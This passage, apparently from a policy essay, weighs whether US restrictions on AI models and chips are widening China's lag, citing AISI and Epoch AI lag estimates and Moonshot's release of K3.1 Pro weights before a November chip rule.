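Delay may also speed up foreign substitutes. Restrictions on American models gave Z.ai a selling point in June, and restrictions on chips bring Huawei customers. The effect doesn't appear to be large, since open models haven't been catching up quickly on every measure. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell between 2025 and July 2026 and then broadly held, while Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from three months to four. These figures also give little support to the controls, since a policy that was holding Chinese developers back should have produced a clearer increase in the lag. The November chip rule has not had a fair test, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before it took effect.
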